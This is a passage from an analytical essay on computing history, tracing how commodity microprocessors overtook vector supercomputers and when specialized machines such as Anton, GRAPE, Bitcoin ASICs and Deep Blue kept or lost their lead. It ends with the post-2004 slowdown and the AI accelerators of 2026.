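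Amdahl's law gives close to a third for Bell's tuned workload if the two machines have equal scalar speed and the Cray gets a tenfold speedup from its vector unit. The tenfold figure was only an example, so the exact match is luck, but Brooks did find roughly equal scalar speed on two full programs. One simulated a computer network and did no floating-point work. The other followed particles through a nuclear reactor and had many branches. Brooks had timed them partly on a slower IBM model and adjusted for the clock rate. By his figures, the faster model ran at about 120% of the Y-MP's speed on the network program and 88% on the reactor program.

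These results were worse than Brooks had led people to expect. In November he had claimed that another new chip, the MIPS R6000, matched a traditional supercomputer even on code that was not purely scalar. But the difference in price far outweighed a threefold or fivefold deficit in performance. Brooks compared IBM's advertised price of $13,000 with about $3 million per Y-MP processor, a ratio of 230. The advertised price was probably for a slower model than the one he rated, but even at five times that price, the IBM machine would have done about 15 times as much computing per dollar as the Cray on Livermore's average workload.

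Bell had made a similar comparison for Ardent's latest Titan in *Technical Computing Alternatives* (1989). The Titan ran the Livermore loops about half as fast as a Cray Y-MP processor and solved a small system of equations a sixth as fast, at a twentieth of the price. Its speed had doubled in 18 months, while a new supercomputer took at least three years to develop and more often five to seven. Bell was Ardent's chief scientist, so he had an interest in the result, but the Titan outperformed the Cray per dollar even when solving the equations, the weaker of its two tests.

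### Bell's forecasts

Bell had published his forecasts a month before Brooks's post, in *The future of high performance computers in science and engineering* (1989). He expected single-chip RISC processors to overtake every minicomputer and mainframe on nearly every significant test by the end of that year. He also predicted that a computer would reach a teraflop, a trillion floating-point operations per second, by 1995, and that it would be either a SIMD machine with thousands of processing elements or a network of more than 1,000 separate computers. He did not expect traditional vector supercomputers to reach that speed until 2000.

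By 1992 Bell had dropped the SIMD option. He still expected a computer with a peak speed of one teraflop by the end of 1995, for about $40 million or less, and advised the government not to spend several hundred million dollars to get one sooner. Microprocessors were improving by about 60% a year. Supercomputer clock rates rose by about 14% a year and the number of processors by about 18%, for a combined 35%. At those rates, by the race formula, a tenfold supercomputer lead would last another 13 years for a program that can use all the extra processors, but only seven for a program that runs on one. Brooks's "few years" was optimistic in both cases.

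Intel's ASCI Red was the first computer to sustain a teraflop on the TOP500's equation-solving test, in June 1997. Bell's date was about two years early, although he had forecast peak speed, which is easier to reach. His date for vector machines was better, as NEC and Fujitsu announced models with peak speeds above a teraflop in 1998 and 1999. His worst guess was that Kendall Square Research's machine would be the blueprint for later parallel computers, since the company collapsed in 1994. He also underestimated parallelism. According to his own slides (Bell, 2017), he forecast in 1987 that parallelism would bring a hundredfold gain by 1997, but ASCI Red had 9,152 computers.

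### What became of Brooks's predictions

In 2002 the Jargon File added a note to its entry saying that Brooks was right. He was certainly right about scalar code, at least for programs that made good use of a cache. He had accepted that condition in the original discussion. In his own tests, the best microprocessors matched Cray's then-current machine within five months of the first post.

Vector code took longer. The dates below come from Strohmaier and colleagues, who compile the TOP500 list. "Conventional" here means a vector machine whose processors share one memory.

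| List | Position of vector machines and microprocessors |
|---|---|
| June 1993 | Parallel machines of the newer kinds make up 156 of the 500 systems; five of the top ten are conventional vector machines |
| June 1996 | A conventional vector machine, NEC's SX-4, makes the top ten for the last time |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red is first, and six of the top ten are Cray T3Es, built from microprocessors |
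| November 1998 | All of the top ten use microprocessors; the highest vector machine is 18th |
| June 1999 | About six systems are clusters of workstations or PCs |

Cray made 40% of the machines on the June 1993 list and 60% of the vector machines on it, so about two thirds of the 500 were still vector machines nearly four years after Brooks's post. Vector processors also held first place for much of the mid-1990s. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, a network of many vector processors, topped four lists from November 1993 onward.

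Microprocessors eventually took over largely because supercomputers used more of them. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the average number of processors in a TOP500 system grew by 30% a year, excluding SIMD machines. The speed of each processor grew by 40% a year, less than the 58% they expected from Moore's law, and they suspected this was because microprocessors were replacing vector processors that were individually more powerful. Brooks was right that vector machines would lose most of their customers to microprocessors, but he expected it several years too early. Even when the shift came, a single microprocessor often could not match the vector processor it replaced.

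His description of future supercomputers was the most accurate part. ASCI Red had more than 9,000 Intel processors of a kind sold for ordinary computers. The US government bought it for a programme to simulate its nuclear weapons, and Brooks's laboratory got an IBM machine with 5,856 processors through the same programme. Cray Research had itself moved to DEC's Alpha microprocessor in 1993 with the T3D. Its engineers designed the network and most of the circuitry around each chip, and the processors communicated faster than those in any earlier parallel machine. But they left out the second-level cache that Alpha workstations had, and this slowed calculations considerably.

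Brooks underestimated how far commodity parts would spread. IBM built its SP machines from its workstation technology, and competitors mocked the first one as a mere cluster of workstations. Groups that assembled their own clusters from workstations or PCs relied even more on commodity parts. Strohmaier and colleagues thought they were undercounting these clusters because no manufacturer submitted test results for them. Brooks also wrongly expected thousands of processors to share one memory through caches that were kept consistent. The machines that filled the top ten in the late 1990s instead had separate memories and passed messages between them.

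His forecast of a terrible 1990 for makers of custom machines looks more accurate than it was because of one company, Control Data. Its total of installed vector computers fell from 62 to 24 that year, so the overall number rose only from 404 to 413. Excluding Control Data, the number grew by 14% in 1990, 15% in 1991 and 19% in 1992.

Control Data's troubles had little to do with microprocessors. It closed its subsidiary ETA, the maker of McCalpin's machine, in April 1989, six months before Brooks's post. The largest ETA-10 had a peak speed well above that of any Cray. Strohmaier and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a standard operating system and standard programming tools. ETA's closure shows that cheap chips did not cause every supercomputer maker's failure, and that a lead in raw speed no longer guaranteed sales.

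The price of ECL did more damage to Cray Research. In 1989 Paul Rodman of Multiflow had reassured himself that nearly all high-end processors still used ECL, even though people had been predicting its end for ten years. But by the mid-1990s Fujitsu and NEC had moved their vector machines to CMOS. Cray introduced one more large ECL machine, the T-90, in 1995. It cost too much for its performance and sold poorly, and Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, bought the company in 1996.

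Brooks's slogan, "No one will survive the attack of the killer micros!", was only partly right as a forecast about companies. Of 14 major supercomputer makers in the early 1990s, only IBM, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were still independent in 1999. The three Japanese companies had all made their names in supercomputing with vector machines. Many of the firms that failed, including Thinking Machines, had built their computers from microprocessors, and Intel closed its general supercomputer business in 1996. Businesses were buying more of the large machines, and industrial sites' share of the TOP500 systems rose from 17% in June 1995 to 48% four years later, with databases the fastest-growing use. Workstation makers such as Sun and Silicon Graphics could sell these customers the same models they sold as office servers, which spread the design cost over a market that a company making only scientific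 supercomputers could not reach.

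## Which specialized machines kept their lead, and why

NEC, one of the four supercomputer makers still independent in 1999, was still delivering vector machines in 2023. It sold them to customers whose programs depend on memory bandwidth, which grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed in microprocessors. A few other specialized computers have also kept a lead, for different reasons.

### The gap between processors and memory

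In 1989 McCalpin had doubted that commodity chips would acquire the bandwidth that vector code needs, and two years later he introduced a test to measure it. STREAM times four operations on rows of numbers that are much too long for a processor's cache. In one of them, the triad, the computer multiplies each number in a row by a constant, adds a number from a second row and stores the result in a third:

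$$a_i = b_i + q\,c_i$$

Each element moves 24 bytes, as in the earlier temperature example, so the result depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

McCalpin's *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance* reported results for many computers around 1995. Shared-memory machines with caches typically sustained only 5% to 10% of the bandwidth their arithmetic units could use. Vector machines could load or store about one number per arithmetic operation. They also delivered more speed per dollar on the triad benchmark than any of the cached shared-memory machines, and slightly more than the best single-processor workstations. McCalpin then worked for Silicon Graphics, which sold cached shared-memory machines, so he had no commercial reason to favour this result. Brooks had found that IBM's workstation had a large price advantage on Livermore's average workload, but that advantage disappeared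 on long rows of numbers.

Peak arithmetic speed per processor socket has grown 50% to 60% a year, while memory bandwidth has grown about 23%, according to *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (McCalpin, 2021). At those rates, the ratio between them doubles roughly every three years. The delay before requested data arrives has also grown, by about 4% a year. Memory lagged because its makers concentrated on capacity and because a wider connection needs more pins, which cost money.

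McCalpin told Trader (2016), in *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends*, that the weather program WRF spent about 30% of its time on memory access in 2006, but about 70% when it ran on processors from around 2015. The ratio of calculating time to memory time had fallen from 2.3 to 0.43, so calculation had sped up about five times as much as memory access.

By the race formula, if microprocessors improve on such programs by 23% a year instead of 52%, a specialized machine's tenfold lead lasts 11 years instead of 5.5.

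### Hennessy's prediction and the Earth Simulator

Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector supercomputer, led the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers from June 2002 until 2004. In 1997 John Hennessy had predicted that vector supercomputers would vanish within five or ten years. The Earth Simulator had 640 nodes with eight NEC vector processors each and cost $350 million, according to The Next Platform.

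On the TOP500's equation-solving test, the Earth Simulator sustained 35.9 teraflops, or 88% of its peak. The previous leader, IBM's microprocessor-based ASCI White, had sustained 7.2 teraflops, or 59%. That test reuses data heavily and puts little strain on memory, which suits microprocessors. In 2002 Satoru Shingu and colleagues ran a model of the global atmosphere on the Earth Simulator at 26.6 teraflops, 65% of its peak. In 2004 Leonid Oliker and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared several scientific programs on the Earth Simulator and on microprocessor machines. A plasma simulation that streamed through large arrays ran at more than half of peak speed on the Earth Simulator, but at about a tenth or less on machines from IBM and Silicon Graphics. A materials program that reused its data reached about the same share of peak on some of the microprocessor machines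 as on the Earth Simulator.

But microprocessors were so cheap that a cluster of them could leave most of its peak speed unused and still do the same work for less money. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5.2 million, not counting the building and much student labour. The cluster had a peak speed of 17.6 teraflops and offered nearly 30 times as much peak speed per dollar as the Earth Simulator. Even a program that used ten times as large a share of the Earth Simulator's peak as of the cluster's would have cost about a third as much to run on the cluster, assuming it could run efficiently over the cluster's network. The Japanese government had bought the Earth Simulator for climate and earthquake research, where the speed of the whole machine mattered more than speed per dollar.

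Hennessy's deadline passed in 2007, the year NEC introduced another vector model, the SX-9. His prediction was literally wrong but closer to right about the market, since vector machines became rare. A large NEC system that Tohoku University acquired in 2023 ranked 76th on the November 2024 TOP500 list.

### NEC's later machines

In 2017 NEC moved its vector processor onto a card that plugs into an ordinary server (Feldman 2017, *NEC Unveils New HPC Platform with Vector Engine Offload*). According to NEC's *Primary features of the SX-Aurora TSUBASA product line*, the card could do 2.45 trillion operations and move 1.2 trillion bytes per second. It therefore moved about half a byte per operation, compared with four bytes in the Earth Simulator's processors. NEC, too, had been unable to increase memory bandwidth as fast as arithmetic speed. By 2022 it had doubled the bandwidth to 2.45 trillion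 bytes per second, an improvement of about 15% a year, which is slower than the 23% McCalpin gives for ordinary processors.

The remaining efficiency advantage is small. According to The Next Platform's *Compute Is Easy, Memory Is Harder And Harder*, the fastest supercomputers reach only 1% to 5% of their peak speed on HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory. Tohoku's NEC machine reaches 5.5%.

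In 2023 NEC abandoned a government-funded project to develop a low-power accelerator, a chip that takes over one kind of calculation from the main processor. Satoshi Matsuoka, director of Riken's supercomputing centre, said the company expected commercial accelerators to reach its targets anyway. NEC told The Next Platform that it was continuing its existing vector line, though two future models were only at the planning stage. The current Earth Simulator combines AMD processors with NEC vector cards and Nvidia graphics processors, according to its operator, JAMSTEC. AIwire's *RIKEN Launches International Initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for ‘FugakuNEXT’ Development* (2025) reports that Japan's next flagship supercomputer will be the first of the country's flagships to use graphics processors.

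Meanwhile, makers of ordinary processors had copied vector arithmetic. In 1997 Intel added instructions that worked on several small whole numbers at once, mainly for sound and video. By 1999 its chips could handle four floating-point numbers at a time, and by 2017 its server chips could handle eight of the longer, 64-bit numbers that scientists use. McCalpin lists the growing width of these vector units among the reasons for the rapid rise in peak speed. The units were cheap to add because they took up only chip area, and chipmakers did not add the kind of memory system that had made a Cray expensive.

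### Anton

McCalpin suggested in 2016 that if no affordable general design could supply enough bandwidth, buyers might turn to several computers, each customized for a few applications. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, was already making such computers. Its Anton machines do almost nothing except simulate the movements of proteins and other biological molecules.

The program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. With steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is $10^{-15}$ seconds), simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps. The steps have to run in order, so extra processors help only if they shorten each step. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Request for Proposals for Biomolecular Simulation Time on Anton* (2025) says that its 64-chip Anton 3 can simulate 42.3 microseconds a day for a virus and the surrounding water, 1.07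 million atoms in total. That comes to 196,000 steps per second, which gives the chips about 5 microseconds per step to calculate all the forces and exchange the results.

Most of the work is computing forces between pairs of atoms. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip designed around the physics of these forces. The number of atoms within a distance $r$ grows as $r^3$, while the electrical force falls as $1/r^2$, so most pairs are far apart and exert weak forces, which need less precise arithmetic. Each force unit therefore has one large circuit for near pairs and three small ones for far pairs. The chips also have their own network, which compresses most messages with methods designed for this application. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, consider such features critical to the machine's lead.

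Adam Butts, one of the designers, said in 2021 that one Anton 3 chip was about 20 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, the leading graphics processor of the time, at running his company's own simulation software. Shaw and Moraes (2021) claimed in *Anton 3* that the whole machine was more than 100 times as fast as any other available supercomputer. The larger figure is plausible because graphics processors lose time communicating when many of them share a simulation, though both figures come from Anton's maker. Pittsburgh's 2025 document still describes Anton as about 100 times as fast as other available platforms.

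Graphics processors have improved since 2021, but much of the improvement has been for AI. On one test published by the makers of Amber, a widely used simulation program, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 is only 1.27 times as fast as the A100 of 2020. At that rate, 13% a year, a twentyfold lead would last 25 years. Other Amber tests show larger gains, and this one simplifies the water around the molecule, which Anton's users do not do. Still, Exxact, a company that sells computers for these simulations, advises in *AMBER Molecular Dynamics NVIDIA GPU Benchmarks* that Nvidia's most expensive chips are geared towards AI and are poor value for this work.

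Anton exists because of an unusual buyer. The Next Platform reports that David Shaw, who made his fortune with a hedge fund, paid for three generations of chips and a team of just under 40 people. The company finished the designs in 2007, 2012 and 2020, and it does not sell the machines. A full Anton 3 has 512 chips. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of designing a chip with the newest manufacturing technology at $80 million. If Anton 3 cost that much to design and the company made 1,000 chips in all, the design cost would be $80,000 per chip, which few commercial buyers would accept even for a large lead.

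The designers also included programmable processors in each chip, partly to protect against changes in method. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) describes this as a "hedge against algorithmic uncertainty". Even so, Pittsburgh accepts only standard kinds of simulation in a rectangular box, with between 100,000 and 8.5 million atoms. Researchers who want to simulate atoms whose charges respond to their neighbours have to use another computer.

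### GRAPE

Astronomers at the University of Tokyo had been building specialized computers, called GRAPE, for a similar calculation since 1989. They used standard parts at first and their own chips from about 1991. Simulating a star cluster requires calculating the gravitational force between every pair of stars. A cluster of $N$ stars has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or about five billion for 100,000 stars. The GRAPE chips had the formula for the force between two stars built into their circuits. An ordinary computer updated the stars' positions and handled the remaining tasks, which together were such a small share of the work that the computer's speed hardly mattered.

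GRAPE-4 reached a peak of one teraflop in 1995, two years before ASCI Red, although only on this calculation. In 2002, GRAPE-6 had 2,048 chips and a peak of about 64 teraflops. Its peak was higher than the Earth Simulator's, and it cost only a few million dollars.

Within five years, a graphics card made for video games had overtaken the GRAPE-6 chips. Each chip could calculate about 540 million pairs per second. In 2007 Lars Nyland, Mark Harris and Jan Prins reported more than 10 billion per second on an Nvidia card that cost about $600. The card used less precise arithmetic and calculated less for each pair, so the nearly twentyfold difference overstates its advantage. But Nvidia released faster cards every year or two, while the GRAPE team had to raise research money for each new chip. In 2009 Evghenii Gaburov, Stefan Harfst and Simon Portegies Zwart released a library that let graphics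 cards accept the same commands as a GRAPE-6. Astronomers could then change their hardware without changing their programs, and most of this work has since moved to graphics processors.

GRAPE lost its large lead even though the gravity calculation it was built for had not changed. Games also need the same arithmetic on many independent pieces of data, so millions of players were paying for its competitor, the graphics processor. Anton was better protected because the mass market had little use for a network that could finish a simulation step in microseconds. *On the Feasibility of FPGA Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2018) judges MDGRAPE-4, a later molecular-simulation chip from a related project at Riken in Japan, less successful than Anton despite a similar design.

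### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that, when combined with a batch of recent transactions and run through a fixed scrambling function called SHA-256, gives a sufficiently small result. They can only guess, so they run the same function trillions of times. The function needs almost no memory, so a designer can fill nearly the whole chip with copies of one circuit.

Miners used ordinary processors in 2009, turned to graphics cards in 2010 and began to receive custom chips in early 2013. The custom chips' lead has since grown so large that graphics cards are not a serious alternative. A machine that the Chinese company Bitmain introduced in 2023 makes 200 trillion attempts per second with 3,500 watts, while a high-end graphics card of the same period makes perhaps 10 billion with 450 watts. The custom machine therefore does more than 2,000 times as much per unit of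 electricity.

The network automatically makes the puzzle harder when miners add computing power, so a miner with inefficient hardware earns less while paying the same electricity bill. This creates a large, regular market for new chips. Each mining machine becomes obsolete within a few years, but its replacement is also specialized.

Two other currencies show how much this depends on a fixed algorithm. In April 2018 Monero's developers changed its mining function to make custom chips useless. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left machines built for its mining function with only minor currencies to mine.

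### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It was an IBM SP parallel computer with 480 custom chess chips, and it examined about 200 million positions per second. In late 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary PC with two Intel processors and examined about 8 million positions per second.

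The PC was still 25 times slower than Deep Blue, so faster chips cannot explain the whole change. If microprocessors improved by 52% a year, they became 43 times as fast between the matches. A comparable PC in 1997 would then have examined about 190,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Faster chips reduced that gap by a factor of 43, and better software made up for the remaining factor of 25. By this rough estimate, chips account for slightly more than half of the change on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips alone would have needed nearly 17 years to close the gap, according to the race formula.

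This comparison treats the two victories as equal achievements, though the programs never played each other and the champions were different people. It also leaves out the second processor in the 2006 machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke found an even larger role for software. He estimated that modern chess programs running on a 1994 desktop computer could have beaten the world champion.

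Much of the software progress came from examining fewer positions. For example, a program can let its opponent move twice in a row, and if its position is still winning, it can usually skip that line. Deep Fritz used this method and Deep Blue did not. A programmer can try such an idea in an afternoon, but Deep Blue's designers had built much of the search and evaluation into its chips. They could adjust the weights of different features of a position, but a deeper change required a new chip. IBM retired the machine after the match, and nobody had a reason to pay for another.

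### Conditions for survival

| Machine | Lead over general hardware | Method | Who paid for new designs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines | Small, and shrinking quickly | Compilers improved | Too few buyers | Lost |
| NEC vector machines | Large on memory-bound programs, later small | Fairly stable | Mainly public laboratories | Survived in a small niche |
| Anton | About 100 times for whole machines | Stable, with some programmable hardware | One wealthy founder | Kept its lead |
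| GRAPE | Large at first | Stable | Research grants | Lost to graphics processors |
| Bitcoin chips | More than 2,000 times per unit of electricity | Fixed by the network's rules | Many miners | Replaced general hardware |
| Deep Blue | About 1,000 times in raw speed | Improved rapidly | IBM, for one match | Lost to software |

A specialized machine is more likely to keep its lead when the lead comes from something that mass-market chips lack and their buyers do not want. Anton's network fits this description, but GRAPE's arithmetic did not. The method the machine runs must also stay the same for at least as long as it takes to design a chip and recover its cost. The size of the original lead does not explain which machines kept it, since Deep Blue lost a larger lead than Anton's.

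A specialized maker then needs money for its next design, which can come from large sales, as in Bitcoin mining, or from one buyer who values speed far above cost. NEC's position is weaker because its public customers value speed but have limited budgets and can now buy graphics processors with similar memory.

These conditions are tentative because they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Six machines are a small sample for four conditions, and applying each condition takes some judgement. In 2002 GRAPE would probably have met every condition except volume, which Anton also fails. The difference between them is that gamers would soon finance a chip that competed with GRAPE, and that is obvious only in hindsight. The conditions might also look different if failed projects that left no record were included. Monero and Ethereum offer better evidence because the algorithm changed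 while the chips stayed the same, but they support only the condition about stable methods.

Anton could provide a fairer test of this explanation, since its future is still open. If the explanation is right, Anton's lead should shrink steadily once Shaw stops paying for new chips, even if the physics and the method remain the same. A single chip's twentyfold lead would last about seven years if graphics processors improved by 52% a year, but decades at the rate measured on the Amber test. The lead should shrink faster if AI companies start paying for much faster communication between graphics processors, because slow communication between them has so far protected Anton. If the lead held steady through both changes, the explanation would be wrong.

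## The slowdown after 2004 and the return of specialized chips

Until about 2004, general-purpose processors improved by 52% a year. After 2005 the rate was 22%, on Hennessy and Patterson's measure, which Thompson and Spanuth quote. By the race formula, this slowdown extended the life of a tenfold speed lead from 5.5 years to almost 12, so designers of specialized chips had about twice as long to earn back their costs.

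### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard scaling required chipmakers to lower the voltage each time they shrank their transistors. But a transistor that works at a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it produces heat even when the transistor is idle. By about 2005 leakage was so bad that chipmakers could hardly lower the voltage any further.

Suppose a transistor's dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their old values, while its voltage stays the same and it switches 1.4 times as often. By the earlier formula, its power is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or 0.98, of its old value, but its area has halved, so each square millimetre gives off twice as much heat. Even if the clock speed doesn't change, the heat per square millimetre rises by 43%, so only 70% of the transistors can switch at once without overheating the chip. After three such generations, the share falls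 to 34%.

Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004. A 2016 server chip that Thompson and Spanuth use as an example ran at 2.6 to 3.5 GHz. Chipmakers used their extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors that share one chip. By Amdahl's law, extra cores do little for a program that cannot divide its work among them.

Engineers call the transistors that must stay off "dark silicon". Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, counts it among the pressures that led designers back to specialized hardware. A circuit that only decodes video takes up chip area, but it produces almost no heat when off and uses less power than a general-purpose core when on. Phone makers had the most to gain because phone batteries are small. By 2018 general-purpose processors covered less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

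### The purchase model at 8% a year

Thompson and Spanuth also found that the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 2000–2004 to 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. The table shows the results of their purchase model with the 8% rate and all other inputs unchanged.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% | Chips needed at 8% | Cost per chip at 8% | $T$ at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
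| 100x | 83,000 | 15,000 | $2,050 | 82 years |
| 10x | 167,000 | 27,000 | $1,161 | 46 years |
| 2x | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | $420 | 17 years |

When general-purpose chips were improving faster, an application with a market of about 83,000 chips needed a hundredfold speedup to justify designing a specialized chip. At the slower rate of improvement, a twofold speedup is enough.

The exact numbers are hard to believe because, in the last column of the top row, the buyer keeps one chip for 82 years, which is longer than the time since ENIAC. In the earlier four-year version, the thresholds are about 3,500, 37,000 and 250,000 chips at 8%, compared with 7,400, 83,000 and 920,000 at 48%. The slowdown still helps specialized chips there, but it cuts the number needed by between a half and three quarters, while the original model cuts it by more than 80% in every row.

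The model also assumes that buyers replace a general-purpose chip every four years, but Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were waiting five or six. Waiting longer makes it cheaper to stay with general-purpose chips, so a six-year cycle raises the original model's threshold for a tenfold advantage from 27,000 to about 41,000.

### Did prices really stop falling?

The 8% figure comes from the US government's producer price index for microprocessors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that this index has probably been biased since the early 2000s. The index tracks the price of each chip model over time. That worked while Intel cut the prices of old models whenever it launched better ones, but during the 2000s Intel increasingly left the old prices unchanged.

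Suppose a chip costs $300 and Intel then introduces one that is 40% faster at the same price. If the old chip's list price stays at $300, the official price index records no change, even though $300 now buys 40% more speed. Byrne and two colleagues instead estimated how prices related to performance, and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 8% in the official index. Their estimates had closely matched the index up to 2004.

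When the price falls by 43%, the same money buys 1/0.57, or 1.75, times as much performance, a gain of 75%. Thompson and Spanuth's paper is inconsistent on this point, because its chart labels the 48% and 8% as yearly price declines but its model uses them as gains in performance per dollar. The difference is trivial at 8% but large at 48%, because a 48% price decline is a 92% gain in performance per dollar. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters for a chip with a tenfold speed advantage.

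| Source of the rate | Yearly gain per dollar | $T$ | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index, 2008–2013 | 8% | 46 years | 27,000 |
| SPECint after 2005, if chip prices stay constant | 22% | 18 years | 74,000 |
| Official index, 2000–2004, as Thompson and Spanuth use it | 48% | 9 years | 167,000 |
| Byrne and colleagues, 2008–2013, converted | 75% | 6 years | 271,000 |
| Official index, 2000–2004, converted | 92% | 6 years | 340,000 |

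With the converted rates, the threshold falls only from 340,000 to 271,000, so the slowdown hardly changed the case for specialized chips. The true threshold is probably between 271,000 and the 27,000 in the top row. SPECint, which measures speed directly and does not depend on Intel's pricing, shows a clear slowdown. But it times one program at a time, so it misses most of the benefit of extra cores, and this may explain part of the gap between the two figures. A buyer whose program used one core had more reason to look for specialized hardware than one whose program used all of them.

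### The fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the growth cycle that favoured general-purpose chips could also reverse. When the chips improve more slowly, customers replace them less often, and some switch to specialized chips. Sales growth weakens just as each new generation becomes more expensive to develop, so makers release new generations less often. This slows improvement further and leads more customers to switch.

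In 2018, a factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion. Factory and development costs together had been rising by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. The number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from 25 to three in about 15 years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if these trends continued, the industry could support only one such company by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They presented this as a sign that the trends had to change, and expected slower progress as a result.

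They also predicted that databases would be left in the "slow lane", because customers' transactions arrive unpredictably and are dangerous to process in parallel. If an account holds $125 and two withdrawals of $100 arrive together, a computer that checks them separately may approve both. Climate modellers would also be left there, because there are too few of them to pay for a specialized chip.

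The cycle cannot explain the original slowdown. Clock speeds had stopped rising by 2005, but only a handful of the TOP500 supercomputers used specialized processors before 2010. Thompson and Spanuth accept this and call the physical limits an external force that started the cycle.

Its record since 2018 is mixed. Customers left, but Intel's spending on research and factories rose from about $29 billion in 2018 to about $40 billion in 2024, even as its revenue fell from $71 billion to $53 billion. Intel could not sustain that spending, and it lost almost $19 billion in 2024. Its main competitor, AMD, increased research spending from $1.4 billion to $6.5 billion over the same period, though much of that went into graphics processors.

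Manufacturing also advanced further than many of Thompson and Spanuth's industry interviewees had expected. They had doubted that shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be worthwhile, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. TSMC makes phone chips and AI chips as well as AMD's general-purpose processors, so customers who switch to specialized chips still help pay for the factories that make general-purpose chips. The fragmenting cycle leaves out this connection, which seems to be its main weakness.

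Processor performance has kept improving, but much more for programs that can use many cores, such as those serving many web users at once, than for programs that run on one. AMD's largest server chip had 32 cores in 2017 and 192 in 2024, an increase of 29% a year. For a single core, Hennessy and Patterson put the improvement since 2015 at only 3.5% a year in the 2017 edition of their textbook. Later designs from Apple and AMD have probably done better than that, but there is no sign of a return to 52%.

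### Supercomputers in late 2026

In November 2026, 291 of the TOP500 systems (58.2%) used accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). These are mostly the largest machines. A year earlier, accelerated systems made up just over half of the list but had 86.2% of its total computing power, by The Next Platform's calculation. On the June 2026 list, NVIDIA counted 238 systems with its graphics processors, or 86% of the 276 accelerated systems reported in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

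Yet the fastest machine, China's LineShine, has no accelerators. It uses custom processors with 304 cores each, running at 1.55 GHz. It sustains 2.2 exaflops (an exaflop is a million teraflops) on the equation-solving test, compared with 1.8 for the American El Capitan, which uses AMD accelerators. LineShine also leads on the memory-heavy HPCG test. American export controls restrict China's access to the best accelerators, so the decision to do without them may have had more to do with supply than with engineering.

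El Capitan does 60.9 billion operations per second per watt on the equation-solving test, while LineShine does 52.1, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). El Capitan leads by only 17%. On a version of the test that lets machines do much of the work in lower precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.9. If both draw the same power as in the first test, El Capitan does roughly three times as much work per watt as LineShine. Most of its energy advantage therefore comes from low-precision arithmetic, which AI programs can use for nearly everything but many scientific programs cannot.

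Newer accelerators go further in that direction. A Japanese system with Nvidia's B200 chips runs the lower-precision test 24 times as fast as the standard one, compared with 9.6 times for El Capitan. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, writes that hardware makers now put AI first even when this hurts traditional scientific computing.

Still, scientists have benefited from chips they could never have paid to develop. The German Climate Computing Centre's extension, built from Nvidia's GH200 processors, ranks third in the world for energy efficiency. Thompson and Spanuth were right that climate modellers were too small a group to finance a chip, but they underestimated how useful a chip financed by someone else could be.

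The TOP500 shows only a small part of the market. In November 2026, 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up scarce memory and other components. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five large American technology companies owned about 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025.

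### AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon

Even after the slowdown, the first specialized chips often failed. The Cell processor, from IBM, Sony and Toshiba, found its first big use in the PlayStation 3 in 2006, but the Cell line ended three years later, partly because the chip was so hard to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, downsized after weak sales. Nvidia's graphics processors already had a mass market in games, and the company created a programming language, CUDA, to make them easier to use for other purposes.

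The P100, a typical Nvidia chip from 2016, could do 3,584 calculations at once, while an Intel server chip from the same year could do 28. The P100 ran at about a third of the Intel chip's clock speed. It had nearly ten times the memory bandwidth but took much longer to fetch any single number. In Nvidia's tests, suitable programs ran from 5 to more than 35 times as fast on its chips, and deep learning, the method behind modern AI, gained the most. Intel researchers objected that such comparisons used poorly tuned software on the ordinary processor. After they tuned it, an Nvidia chip was still 2.5 times as fast.

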